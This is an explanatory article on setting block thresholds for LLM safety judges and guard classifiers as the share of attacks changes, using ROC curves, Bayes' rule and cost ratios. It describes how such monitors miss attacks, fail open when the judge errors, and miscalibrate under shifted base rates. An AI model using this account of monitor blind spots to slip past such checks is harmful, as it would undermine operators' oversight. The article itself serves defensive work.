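# Setting block thresholds for LLM safety judges when the share of attacks changes

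## What a safety judge scores and how a block threshold works

A safety judge is a language model or classifier that scores each request to an AI system, or each reply from it, for harm. The operator sets a block threshold, and the system refuses when a score is at or above it. Some judges are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. Others are guard models, which developers train only for this job. Meta's Llama Guard is an early example.

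Because judges make mistakes, a low threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, and a high one does the reverse. The right setting depends on how well the judge separates attacks from harmless requests, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and what share of the traffic is malicious. That share can change within a day, even when the judge stays the same.

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out signal detection theory for electronic signals in 1954, and psychology and medicine later adopted it. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), Swets, Dawes and Monahan applied it to yes-or-no diagnoses in general, from breast cancer to cracks in aircraft wings. Blocking a request is the same type of decision, since the system has to act or not act on ambiguous evidence.

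### Where the judge sits

A judge can score the user's request before the main model runs, the model's reply, or the two together. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treated scoring requests and scoring replies as separate tasks because users generally ask for information and AI systems generally provide it. The same guard model did both tasks, and only the wording of its instructions differed.

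The judge's position affects cost and delay too. LiteLLM makes gateway software that passes requests on to model providers, and its *LLM-as-a-Judge* lets an operator run the judge before, during or after the call to the main model. If the judge runs first, a rejected request never reaches the main model. Running both at the same time shortens the wait, but the operator pays for replies that the system then throws away. If the judge runs after the call, it receives the conversation along with the reply.

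Some replies look harmless alone but harmful next to the request that produced them, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built an exchange classifier at Anthropic. It scores the prompt, then scores the reply in batches as the main model generates it, with the prompt as context. Hired testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, although two failures are very few to estimate a rate from. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

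Agents call external tools, which adds more positions where a judge can run. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes one judge for tool calls before they run and another for the data that a tool returns, alongside judges for input and output. *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail for models that handle images and text, calibrates separate thresholds for requests and replies, and for text-only and image-text inputs. A threshold is set for one judge in one position, and there is no reason to expect the same number to work for another judge or position.

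### Three kinds of score

Verbalized confidence is a confidence score that the judge writes as part of its answer. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* documents a check for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk an AI system out of its safety rules. The judge is a language model that writes a yes-or-no flag and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the check fires when the confidence reaches the operator's threshold. OpenAI recommends starting at 0.7, then raising the threshold to 0.8 or 0.9 to reduce false positives or lowering it toward 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that a confidence of 0.7 means a 70% chance of an attack.

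Other products score traffic out of 100 on a reversed scale, where higher is better. In LiteLLM, the judge scores the traffic against several written criteria, the software takes a weighted average, and anything below a pass mark (80 by default) fails. Cloudera's default pass marks are between 70 and 75. Subtracting the average from 100 gives a harm score, but not a probability of attack. For example, Cloudera's input judge gives topic relevance a weight of 25, so a harmless request that is completely off topic would average 75, at the edge of failing. If the judge's call fails or its verdict is unreadable, LiteLLM lets the traffic through, so some attacks will be missed whatever the threshold.

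Not every product works this way. Flowable's guardrail agents return a confidence score for information only, and the pass-or-fail verdict decides.

Token probability comes from inside the model. A language model generates text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Llama Guard begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token serves as the score. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of content moderators, had each judge choose between option A, flag, and option B, do not flag, and computed

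P(A) ÷ (P(A) + P(B)).

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, and spreads the rest over irrelevant tokens, the harm score is 0.75. *Granite Guardian* (2024) refines the method by first adding up the probabilities of spelling variants of "Yes" and "No".

Hu also asked the judge to state its confidence from 1 to 10 in the same answer, so each verdict yielded both kinds of score. The stated confidence refers to whichever option the judge chose, so a 9 out of 10 next to "do not flag" has to enter the threshold rule as a low harm score. Operators can't always choose between token probabilities and stated confidence. Hu tested GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model, through OpenAI's programming interface, which did not provide its token probabilities, so only the verdict and the stated confidence were available.

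A safety classifier sorts inputs into categories, and its score is the probability it assigns to the harmful category. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) gives the full decision rule for a guard on Bangla-language prompts. The guard refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if no category has a probability above 0.55, and allows it if one does. The developers chose these values using 348 labelled prompts and kept a lower refusal threshold, 0.35, for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts. Thresholds on commercial classifiers can be lower or higher than these. Mozilla.ai's page *OpenAI moderation guardrail* shows how to set one at 0.1 to block text that OpenAI's own verdict would allow, while the sample configuration in LiteLLM's *IBM Guardrails* uses 0.8.

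These scores can look identical in a settings file. Mend's *Jailbreak Detection* and OpenAI's check both have a parameter named `confidence_threshold`, but Mend's, which defaults to 0.5, applies to the class probability of a small local classifier, while OpenAI's applies to a number that a language model wrote. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence as interchangeable, because either one can match observed frequencies well while the other matches them badly.

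### The four outcomes

An imaginary service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks. The judge's scores for harmless requests and for attacks each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless requests and 4 for attacks. The scale is arbitrary because a threshold's effect depends only on how the requests rank by score. The operator accepts blocking 0.30% of harmless requests, which puts the threshold at 2.75 (2.748 before rounding). At that threshold, the judge flags 89.5% of attacks.

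All of these numbers are illustrative, though the attack share is believable. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) found 48 unsafe prompts among 21,012 distinct prompts to a Taiwanese assistant, about 0.2%. That is a minimum, because people checked only the 930 prompts that automatic filters had flagged. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses a base rate of 0.88% for harassment in production traffic. Neither figure directly measures the share of attacks.

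Every request ends in one of four ways:

| | Attacks | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 2.75 or more (block) | 895 caught | 2,997 false alarms | 3,892 |
| Score below 2.75 (pass) | 105 missed | 996,003 correctly passed | 996,108 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures are all ratios of cells in this table.

| Measure | Definition | Other names | In the example |
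|---|---|---|---|
| Attack share | Attacks ÷ all requests | Base rate, prevalence | 0.1% |
| Catch rate | Caught attacks ÷ all attacks | Sensitivity, recall, true-positive rate | 89.5% |
| Miss rate | Missed attacks ÷ all attacks | False-negative rate | 10.5% |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms ÷ all harmless requests | False-positive rate | 0.30% |
| Flag precision | Caught attacks ÷ all flags | Positive predictive value | 23% |

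The catch rate uses only the attack column and the false-alarm rate uses only the harmless column, so neither depends on the share of attacks in the traffic. Flag precision uses both columns and falls as attacks become rarer, so most of a judge's flags can be wrong even when its false-alarm rate is 0.30%.

In practice the independence is only approximate. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, covering 416 studies. In that review, false-positive rates tended to be higher where the disease was more common, while sensitivity hardly changed. One reason may be that healthy people also differ in places with more disease. Harmless users could likewise differ on a service with more attacks.

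### One threshold, one point on the curve

A change of threshold moves the catch rate and the false-alarm rate in the same direction. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection) plots the catch rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal one, over all possible thresholds. Each threshold gives one point. Here are three of them for the imaginary service:

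| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Attacks missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.28% | 97.7% | 22,727 | 23 |
| 2.75 | 0.30% | 89.5% | 2,997 | 105 |
| 3.50 | 0.02% | 69.1% | 232 | 309 |

Lowering the threshold from 2.75 to 2.00 catches 82 more attacks a day and blocks almost 20,000 more harmless requests. The judge separates attacks from harmless requests equally well at either threshold. A better judge would have less overlap between its score distributions for the two groups, and its whole curve would lie higher.

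The curve is often summarized by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless request. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, and the imaginary judge reaches 0.998. But a high area can mislead someone choosing a threshold. On a benchmark in which half the conversations were attacks, OpenAI measured an area of 0.928 for its check with the default model, GPT-4.1-mini, yet the same judge caught no attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This can happen when more than 1% of harmless conversations share the judge's top score, so that no threshold can separate them from the attacks. For a service with a million requests a day, even a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 wrongful refusals daily, so only the far left end of the curve is useful for such a service.

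### From a score to the odds of an attack

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more probable that score is for an attack than for a harmless request. In the example it is the height of the attack curve divided by the height of the harmless curve at a score s, which simplifies to

LR(s) = e^(4s − 8).

The ratio is 1 at a score of 2, midway between the two means. It is about 20 at 2.75 and about 400 at 3.5.

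Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the attack share. The probability of an attack given the score is P(s | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(s), and the probability of a harmless request has the same form. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels P(s) and leaves the odds form:

odds of an attack after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio.

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so an attack share of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. A score of exactly 2.75 multiplies those odds by 20, to 20 to 999, which is a probability of about 2%. The service blocks this request even though it is very probably harmless. Blocking it may be sensible if a missed attack does far more damage than a wrongful refusal.

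A flag means only that the score was 2.75 or higher. Its likelihood ratio is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.895 ÷ 0.003, or about 298. Multiplying this by 1 ÷ 999 gives odds of 0.30, or a probability of 23%, which is the flag precision in the table. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) describes a long-standing confusion in the medical literature between this ratio and the ratio for an exact score. On the ROC curve, the ratio for an exact score is the slope of the curve at the corresponding point, while the ratio for a flag is the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point.

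The exact-score ratio is the one that matters for placing a threshold, because moving the threshold slightly changes the outcome only for requests that score right beside it. Swets and colleagues use this ratio to measure how strict a threshold is, and they put practical values between about 5 (strict) and 1/5 (lenient). By that standard, the imaginary service, at 20, is already very strict about what it will block.

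### When the attack share rises

Suppose attacks rise from 0.1% of requests to 1% or 5%, while attacks and harmless requests each look the same as before. The ROC curve does not change, and the old threshold still gives the same catch rate and false-alarm rate. But missed attacks rise from 105 a day to about 1,050 at 1% and 5,250 at 5%. Daily flags rise from 3,892 to about 11,900 at 1% and 47,600 at 5%.

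An operator could see reasons to keep the threshold at 2.75, raise it or lower it. The judge still separates attacks from harmless requests as well as before, which seems a reason to leave the threshold alone. The sharp increase in flags could suggest that the judge has become too sensitive and needs a higher threshold, while the growing number of missed attacks suggests a lower one.

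## Why most flags can be wrong when attacks are rare

On an ordinary day, 2,997 of the imaginary service's 3,892 flags (77%) are wrong, even though the judge's area under the ROC curve is 0.998. Harmless requests outnumber attacks 999 to 1, and a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 298, so a flagged request is still more likely to be harmless than an attack.

The same thing happens with medical tests. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from Germany's public health institute about a rapid COVID-19 test that detects 80% of infections and correctly gives 98% of uninfected people a negative result. Only 2.0% of positive results are correct when 0.05% of the people tested are infected, compared with 81.6% when 10% are infected.

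### Why precision depends mostly on false alarms

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting 10 records. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000 has a flag precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. But if it wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even if it catches every intrusion.

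The reason is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The catch rate can't go above 100%, so a detector that already catches 70% of intrusions can raise the ratio at most 1.43-fold by catching more. Cutting false alarms has no such limit. If the imaginary judge caught all 1,000 attacks with no extra false alarms, its precision would rise from 23% to 25%. If it kept its catch rate and made a tenth as many false alarms, its precision would rise to 75%.

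When Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests, several detectors had false-alarm rates between 10 and 1,000 times too high. The requirement itself rests on a guess about people, namely that a security officer will start to ignore alarms once about half of them are false. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security and borrowed from studies of power stations and paper mills. (Medical screening has better evidence on reviewers who see few true cases.)

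When a judge blocks requests automatically, its false alarms affect harmless users instead of wearing out an officer's patience. Low precision may still be acceptable if a missed attack does enough damage. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is wasteful when intruders are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

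### Why precision on a balanced benchmark does not carry over

Test sets for judges can contain a far larger share of attacks than live traffic does. Half the prompts in OpenAI's benchmark, for example, were attacks. Suppose the imaginary judge, with its threshold at 2.75, faces 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. It catches 895 attacks and wrongly flags 3 harmless prompts, so its precision is 99.7%. In live traffic its precision is 23%, so an operator who relies on the test result will greatly overestimate how many flags are correct.

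The table shows how common measures change with the attack share while the judge and its threshold stay the same. Accuracy is the fraction of all requests that the judge gets right. F1 combines precision and catch rate as 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate).

| Attack share | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flag precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.5% | 0.30% | 99.7% | 94.6% | 0.94 |
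| 5% | 89.5% | 0.30% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 0.92 |
| 1% | 89.5% | 0.30% | 75.1% | 99.6% | 0.82 |
| 0.1% | 89.5% | 0.30% | 23.0% | 99.7% | 0.37 |

Accuracy rises while precision falls sharply, because almost all the traffic is harmless and the judge passes almost all of it. At an attack share of 0.1%, a judge that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, which is more accurate than the real judge.

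A balanced benchmark can also lead an operator to the wrong threshold. On the half-and-half set, lowering the threshold from 2.75 to 2.00 raises accuracy from 94.6% to 97.7% and F1 from 0.94 to 0.98, but in live traffic, where attacks are rarer, the same change would cut precision from 23% to 4%. Probabilities that a judge learned from balanced data are wrong in live traffic for the same reason, though an operator can correct them with labelled traffic.

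The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are more likely to carry over from a benchmark to live traffic, because each describes only attacks or only harmless requests. *Is “no test is better than a bad test”?*, on mass testing for COVID-19, states the usual textbook position that these rates depend on the test and not on the population. That holds only if the benchmark's attacks and harmless prompts resemble the live ones. Axelsson called the realism of the background traffic "a crucial question" for any false-alarm rate from a test, and noted that catch rates fell sharply when detectors met unfamiliar attacks. The medical review that Habibzadeh cites found higher false-positive rates where disease was more common, which is another reason for caution.

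Even a realistic benchmark may be too small to predict live precision. With 3 false alarms among 1,000 harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. Live precision could then be from 9% to 59%. When the attack share is low, an operator needs a very large sample of harmless requests to predict precision, but in most benchmarks half the prompts are attacks.

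Labelling errors can also distort the catch rate measured on live traffic. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found that this distortion is greatest when a disease is rare. Suppose labellers mistake 1 harmless request in 1,000 for an attack. Over a day, that adds 999 false "attacks" to the 1,000 real ones. The judge correctly passes nearly all of the false ones, so its measured catch rate falls from 89.5% to about 45%.

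### Do people neglect base rates?

Reading a flag as near-certain proof of an attack is an example of base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a single case. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and gave probabilities for each man's profession.

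Bayes' rule determines how much the two groups' answers should have differed, however informative the descriptions were, because a description's likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out. The odds of "engineer" should have been (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) = 5.44 times as high in the second group. If the first group gave a description a 50% chance of being of an engineer, the second should have given it about 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%.

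People did use the base rate when they were given no description of the man, correctly answering 30% in one group and 70% in the other. But when they read a description of a man called Dick that was deliberately uninformative about his profession, the median answer was 50% in both groups. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by how well a description fits their picture of an engineer or a lawyer, and that even a worthless description can make them ignore the base rate.

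In 1978, Casscells and colleagues gave 60 medical students and doctors at Harvard a problem closer to the safety judge's. If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, what is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? According to the blog of NEJM, the journal that published the experiment, 11 of the 60 gave the correct answer, about 2%, while 27 answered 95%. The test's catch rate isn't given, but even a test that caught every case would produce about 50 false positives for each true one. In a later quiz reported in Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, 6 of 25 attending physicians answered correctly, and 95% was again the most common answer.

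These experiments helped overturn an earlier, more favorable view of human judgment. According to Lejarraga and Hertwig, a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that probability theory was a good basis for models of how people draw inferences. Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion in 1974.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that the experiments had tested people with numbers in the wrong form. Pocket calculators work with Arabic numerals and would fail badly on binary numbers, they pointed out, and wrong answers to numbers in an unsuitable form don't show that a system can't multiply. One of their problems gave a 1% rate of breast cancer, an 80% chance that a mammogram detects it, and a 9.6% chance of a positive result without it. They also wrote the problem in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases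 from one population:

- 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer.
- 8 of those 10 test positive.
- 95 of the other 990 also test positive.

The answer is then 8 out of 103 (8 + 95), or about 7.8%. The counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to apply it separately.

Sixty students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, worked through 15 such problems. They reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems gave probabilities and 46% when they gave natural frequencies. A shorter wording, which gave only the two numbers needed for the answer, raised these figures to 28% and 50%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later found that physicians also reasoned correctly in 46% of cases with natural frequencies. Percentages of a group ("1% of women") didn't help any more than single-case probabilities, because they still have to be multiplied.

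Participants' written work in the Gigerenzer and Hoffrage study is also evidence against "base-rate neglect" as a general description. The most common wrong method was to multiply the base rate by the catch rate and stop there, which ignores false alarms.

Format can't explain all the errors, though. Half of the answers were still wrong with natural frequencies, and Kahneman and Tversky had already given their base rate as counts of engineers and lawyers. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) reran that problem in *Presentation and Content* to test another possible cause, that people may not think of each description as a random draw from the 100. If they don't, the 30 and the 70 have no obvious bearing on Dick.

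The two camps are closer on the practical question of whether frequencies help. Navarrete and Mandel (2016), in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, note that Kahneman and Tversky had themselves seen the advantage of frequencies. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether they help because human minds evolved to work with counts or because counts make it easy to see which group sits inside which. An operator can use counts without settling that. "Of 3,892 flags yesterday, about 895 were attacks" is harder to misread than "89.5% catch rate, 0.30% false-alarm rate". Most people still make mistakes when given percentages. In the experiment by Hefter and colleagues, between 65% and 93% of 86 physicians and students got each of eight problems wrong, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students.

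### Does it help to tell a judge the attack share?

Many safety judges are language models, so an operator could write the attack share into the judge's instructions. This would work only if the judge adjusted its estimate by the amount Bayes' rule requires. If the stated share goes from 0.1% to 1%, the odds it assigns to an attack should rise about tenfold for every request.

Nobody seems to have published that experiment with a safety judge. In the closest study, *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told language models what share of a set of German texts came from an AI, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. The study compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with versions of them trained further as assistants. Laubrock measured how far the models' answers moved in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), where a correct adjustment adds the same amount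 to every text. Base models moved by less than that amount, and most of the assistant versions moved by more.

These errors can become large when converted from log-odds back to odds. If the odds should rise tenfold, a model that shifts its log-odds by half the right amount would only roughly triple the odds, and one that shifts them by one and a half times the right amount would raise the odds about 32-fold. Most safety judges that follow written instructions are assistant models, so they may be more likely to overreact than underreact, although a task about authorship is only weak evidence about attacks.

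Other experiments test less directly how models combine prior information with evidence, and they have found different biases. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, and other work in which natural frequencies helped language models too. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found the opposite error. Given a proportion that summarized past observations, followed by new observations, one model repeated the old proportion in 36% of its answers and another did so in 74%.

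Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, to estimate the base rates themselves. The models' conclusions were close to what Bayes' rule implied, but they depended heavily on the order of the questions. Claude gave a probability of 100% in all 210 sessions that began with one set of questions, compared with a median of 95% when those questions came last.

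In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) kept the records of intensive-care patients fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate they gave the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. But in about 30% of cases, the new estimate fell at some point as the earlier one rose, which would not happen if the model used the prior consistently. Bayes' rule can't be used to work out how big the shift should have been, because an earlier estimate for the same patient isn't a base rate. Telling the model to look at the evidence first, or warning it against anchoring on the earlier number, did not make its updating reliable.

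How the information arrives can also matter. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models gave their prior beliefs between 20% and 65% of full weight when they received new evidence. Gemma-4-E4B, one of the nine, gave its prior 60% of full weight when the evidence came in a user's sentence and no weight when it came from a tool.

Judges may also ignore context that an operator adds to the prompt, or apply it without regard to the individual case. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most safety judges kept their verdicts on a large majority of samples after receiving extra context. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges documents to check against a record with gaps in it. After a warning that the record might be incomplete, three of the four judges caught most of the faults they had missed, but their false alarms also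 returned. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing the two case by case. A judge that responded to "attacks are common today" in the same way would flag more harmless inputs as well as more attacks.

Writing the attack share into the prompt gains little for a judge that produces a score, even if the judge adjusts for it perfectly. Multiplying every request's odds by ten keeps the requests in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change and the effect is the same as lowering the threshold. The operator can lower the threshold directly, by an exact amount, without relying on the model's arithmetic. Putting the share in the prompt makes more sense for a judge that returns only a yes-or-no verdict, because there is no threshold to move. The operator then has to measure the new catch rate and false-alarm rate on labelled requests.

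## Choosing a threshold for a known attack share and known costs

Suppose the operator of the imaginary service knows that 0.1% of requests are attacks, and has decided that one missed attack does as much damage as 50 wrongly blocked requests, a cost ratio of 50. The operator can use the attack share, the cost ratio and the judge's ROC curve to find the threshold that does the least damage.

### The expected-cost rule

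Take a single request that has a probability p of being an attack, and count costs in wrongly blocked requests. Blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p, because a block is a mistake only if the request is harmless. Letting it pass has an expected cost of 50p. Blocking is cheaper when

50p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/51, or 1.96%.

For any cost ratio, the system should block when p is above 1 ÷ (1 + cost ratio). The attack share doesn't appear in this formula because p already includes it. A request with a 3% chance of being an attack should be blocked whether attacks are common or rare that day.

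*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for medicine by weighing the benefit of treating someone who is ill against the harm of treating someone who is not. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the machine learning version and notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The rule works only if p is a real probability. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested a fixed break-even rule like this one on classifiers that route support tickets. With prompted language models, the rule deferred every ticket in seven conditions because the models' confidence predicted their errors too poorly. Thresholds chosen on labelled data reduced the modelled cost for all four trained classifiers. Elkan had recommended much the same for classifiers that rank cases correctly but give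 probabilities that are too extreme. He suggested finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability.

### The same rule for a raw score

An operator can also apply the rule to scores that aren't probabilities. Blocking pays when the odds of an attack after the score exceed 1 ÷ cost ratio. By Bayes' rule, the system should therefore block when

likelihood ratio > (1 − attack share) ÷ (attack share × cost ratio).

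For the imaginary service, the right-hand side is 0.999 ÷ (0.001 × 50) = 19.98. The judge's likelihood ratio, e^(4s − 8), reaches 19.98 at s = 2 + ln(19.98) ÷ 4 = 2.75. The operator originally chose 2.75 in order to block 0.30% of harmless requests, and it turns out to be the cheapest threshold for a cost ratio of 50. It costs the equivalent of about 8,260 wrongly blocked requests a day:

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Missed attacks × 50 | Daily cost | Cost ratio that makes this threshold best |
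|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 22,727 | 1,140 | 23,870 | 999 |
| 2.75 | 2,997 | 5,260 | 8,260 | 50 |
| 3.50 | 232 | 15,430 | 15,660 | 2.5 |
| No blocking | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | |

The last column shows the cost ratio implied by each threshold, calculated by solving the formula in reverse. An operator who sets the threshold at 3.50 is acting, perhaps unknowingly, as if a missed attack were only 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

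Small errors in the threshold matter little. Moving it by 0.15 in either direction raises the daily cost by about 5%.

### Where the cost ratio comes from

Doctors also have to weigh one kind of mistake against another. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An operator could similarly ask how many harmless requests they would be willing to block to stop one more attack.

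Each cost is the difference between two outcomes for the same request. The cost of a missed attack is the damage it does if it passes, minus any damage it does if blocked. Some attacks that get past the judge fail because the main model refuses them, which lowers the average cost of a miss. Elkan advises measuring all outcomes from one baseline, the situation before the decision, because it is easy to count a lost opportunity in one place and forget it in another.

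The cost ratio can vary widely within one system, as in Elkan's card-payment example, where it depends on the payment amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $100 payment, the cost ratio is (100 + 20) ÷ (2 + 20), or about 5.5, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%. For a $1,000 payment, the ratio is 25.5 and the bank should refuse above 3.8%.

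People can disagree widely about the ratio even with the same facts. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked patients and health professionals to choose between two bowel scans. One found an extra cancer per 5,000 people but sent more healthy people for an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median participant accepted 2,250 extra false positives for each extra cancer found. Professionals accepted 1,250 and patients 4,250, the highest number offered. For polyps, which are less dangerous, the median was 6.

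The patients were weighing risks to themselves. A safety judge's false alarms affect harmless users, while a missed attack may hurt people who have never used the service. A survey of users alone could therefore give too low a ratio.

### Equal-cost lines and the choice of judge

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, turn the expected-cost rule into a picture. The expected cost per request, again in wrongly blocked requests, is

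attack share × miss rate × cost ratio + (1 − attack share) × false-alarm rate.

On the ROC plot, points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope (1 − attack share) ÷ (attack share × cost ratio), the same quantity as before, which is 19.98 for the imaginary service. Lines nearer the top left have lower expected costs, so the best threshold is where the ROC curve touches the lowest-cost line it meets. There the curve and the line have the same slope, and the slope of the curve is the likelihood ratio of the score.

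Rarer attacks make the lines steeper and move the best point left, toward fewer false alarms. A higher cost for a miss relative to a false alarm makes the lines flatter. In Provost and Fawcett's example, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones 5 to 1. The slope is 5 if both mistakes cost the same, and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm.

The attack share can also change which judge is best. Suppose an operator can choose among three judges that give only yes-or-no verdicts, again with a cost ratio of 50 and a million requests a day:

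| Judge | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Daily cost, 0.1% attacks | Daily cost, 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 70% | 15,999 | 150,990 |
| B | 1% | 75% | 22,490 | 134,900 |
| C | 2% | 95% | 22,480 | 44,800 |

Judge A is cheapest when 0.1% of requests are attacks and judge C when 1% are. They cost the same at a share of about 0.15%, where the equal-cost lines are parallel to the line from A to C. (Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark compares real moderators at different attack shares.)

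Judge B is never the best choice, whatever the attack share and the costs, because it lies below the convex hull. The hull is the line a string would follow if stretched tightly over the top of all the points on the plot, from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. Provost and Fawcett show that an operator can reach any point on the hull by choosing between two judges at random. Randomly sending 47% of requests to C and the rest to A matches B's false-alarm rate of 1% but catches 82% of attacks instead of 75%. On a real service, though, the same request could pass one time and fail the next, which users may find hard to accept.

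### Rival rules

Operators often don't know the attack share or can't agree on costs, so they aim for another target. The table applies four such targets, set at illustrative levels, to the imaginary judge at an attack share of 0.1%.

| Rule | Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks missed | Daily cost at a ratio of 50 | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 2.75 | 2,997 | 105 | 8,260 | 50 |
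| False-alarm rate of at most 1% | 2.33 | 9,990 | 47 | 12,340 | 271 |
| Catch rate of at least 99% | 1.67 | 47,050 | 10 | 47,550 | 3,685 |
| Flag precision of at least 50% | 3.16 | 801 | 199 | 10,750 | 10 |
| 2,000 flags a day | 3.04 | 1,170 | 169 | 9,630 | 15 |

Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, the operator sets a ceiling on the false-alarm rate and catches as many attacks as possible without exceeding it. The rule doesn't use the attack share or a cost ratio, so the threshold stays the same when attacks become more common. For a given judge, the operator can set the threshold using only harmless requests, which are easy to collect in large numbers. A promise to block no more than 1% of harmless requests is also easy to explain. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial guardrail, chose a 1% ceiling because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly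 that rate.

A ceiling on false positives can fail on new data if the operator chooses the threshold directly from test-set results. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tuned thresholds on validation data so that three email classifiers would wrongly flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. On new emails, the false-positive rate was 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. Conformal calibration, which ranks each new email's score against the scores of known legitimate emails, kept all three classifiers under 1%. With 2,000 legitimate emails for comparison, it flags a new email only if at most 19 of them score as high or higher.

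With this safety margin, Claude's catch rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, and GPT-4o's fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Claude gave only 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o only 10, so the next stricter threshold could be a large jump. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomized runs of GPT-4o, they got 105 distinct scores and a catch rate of 73.2%, still within the ceiling.

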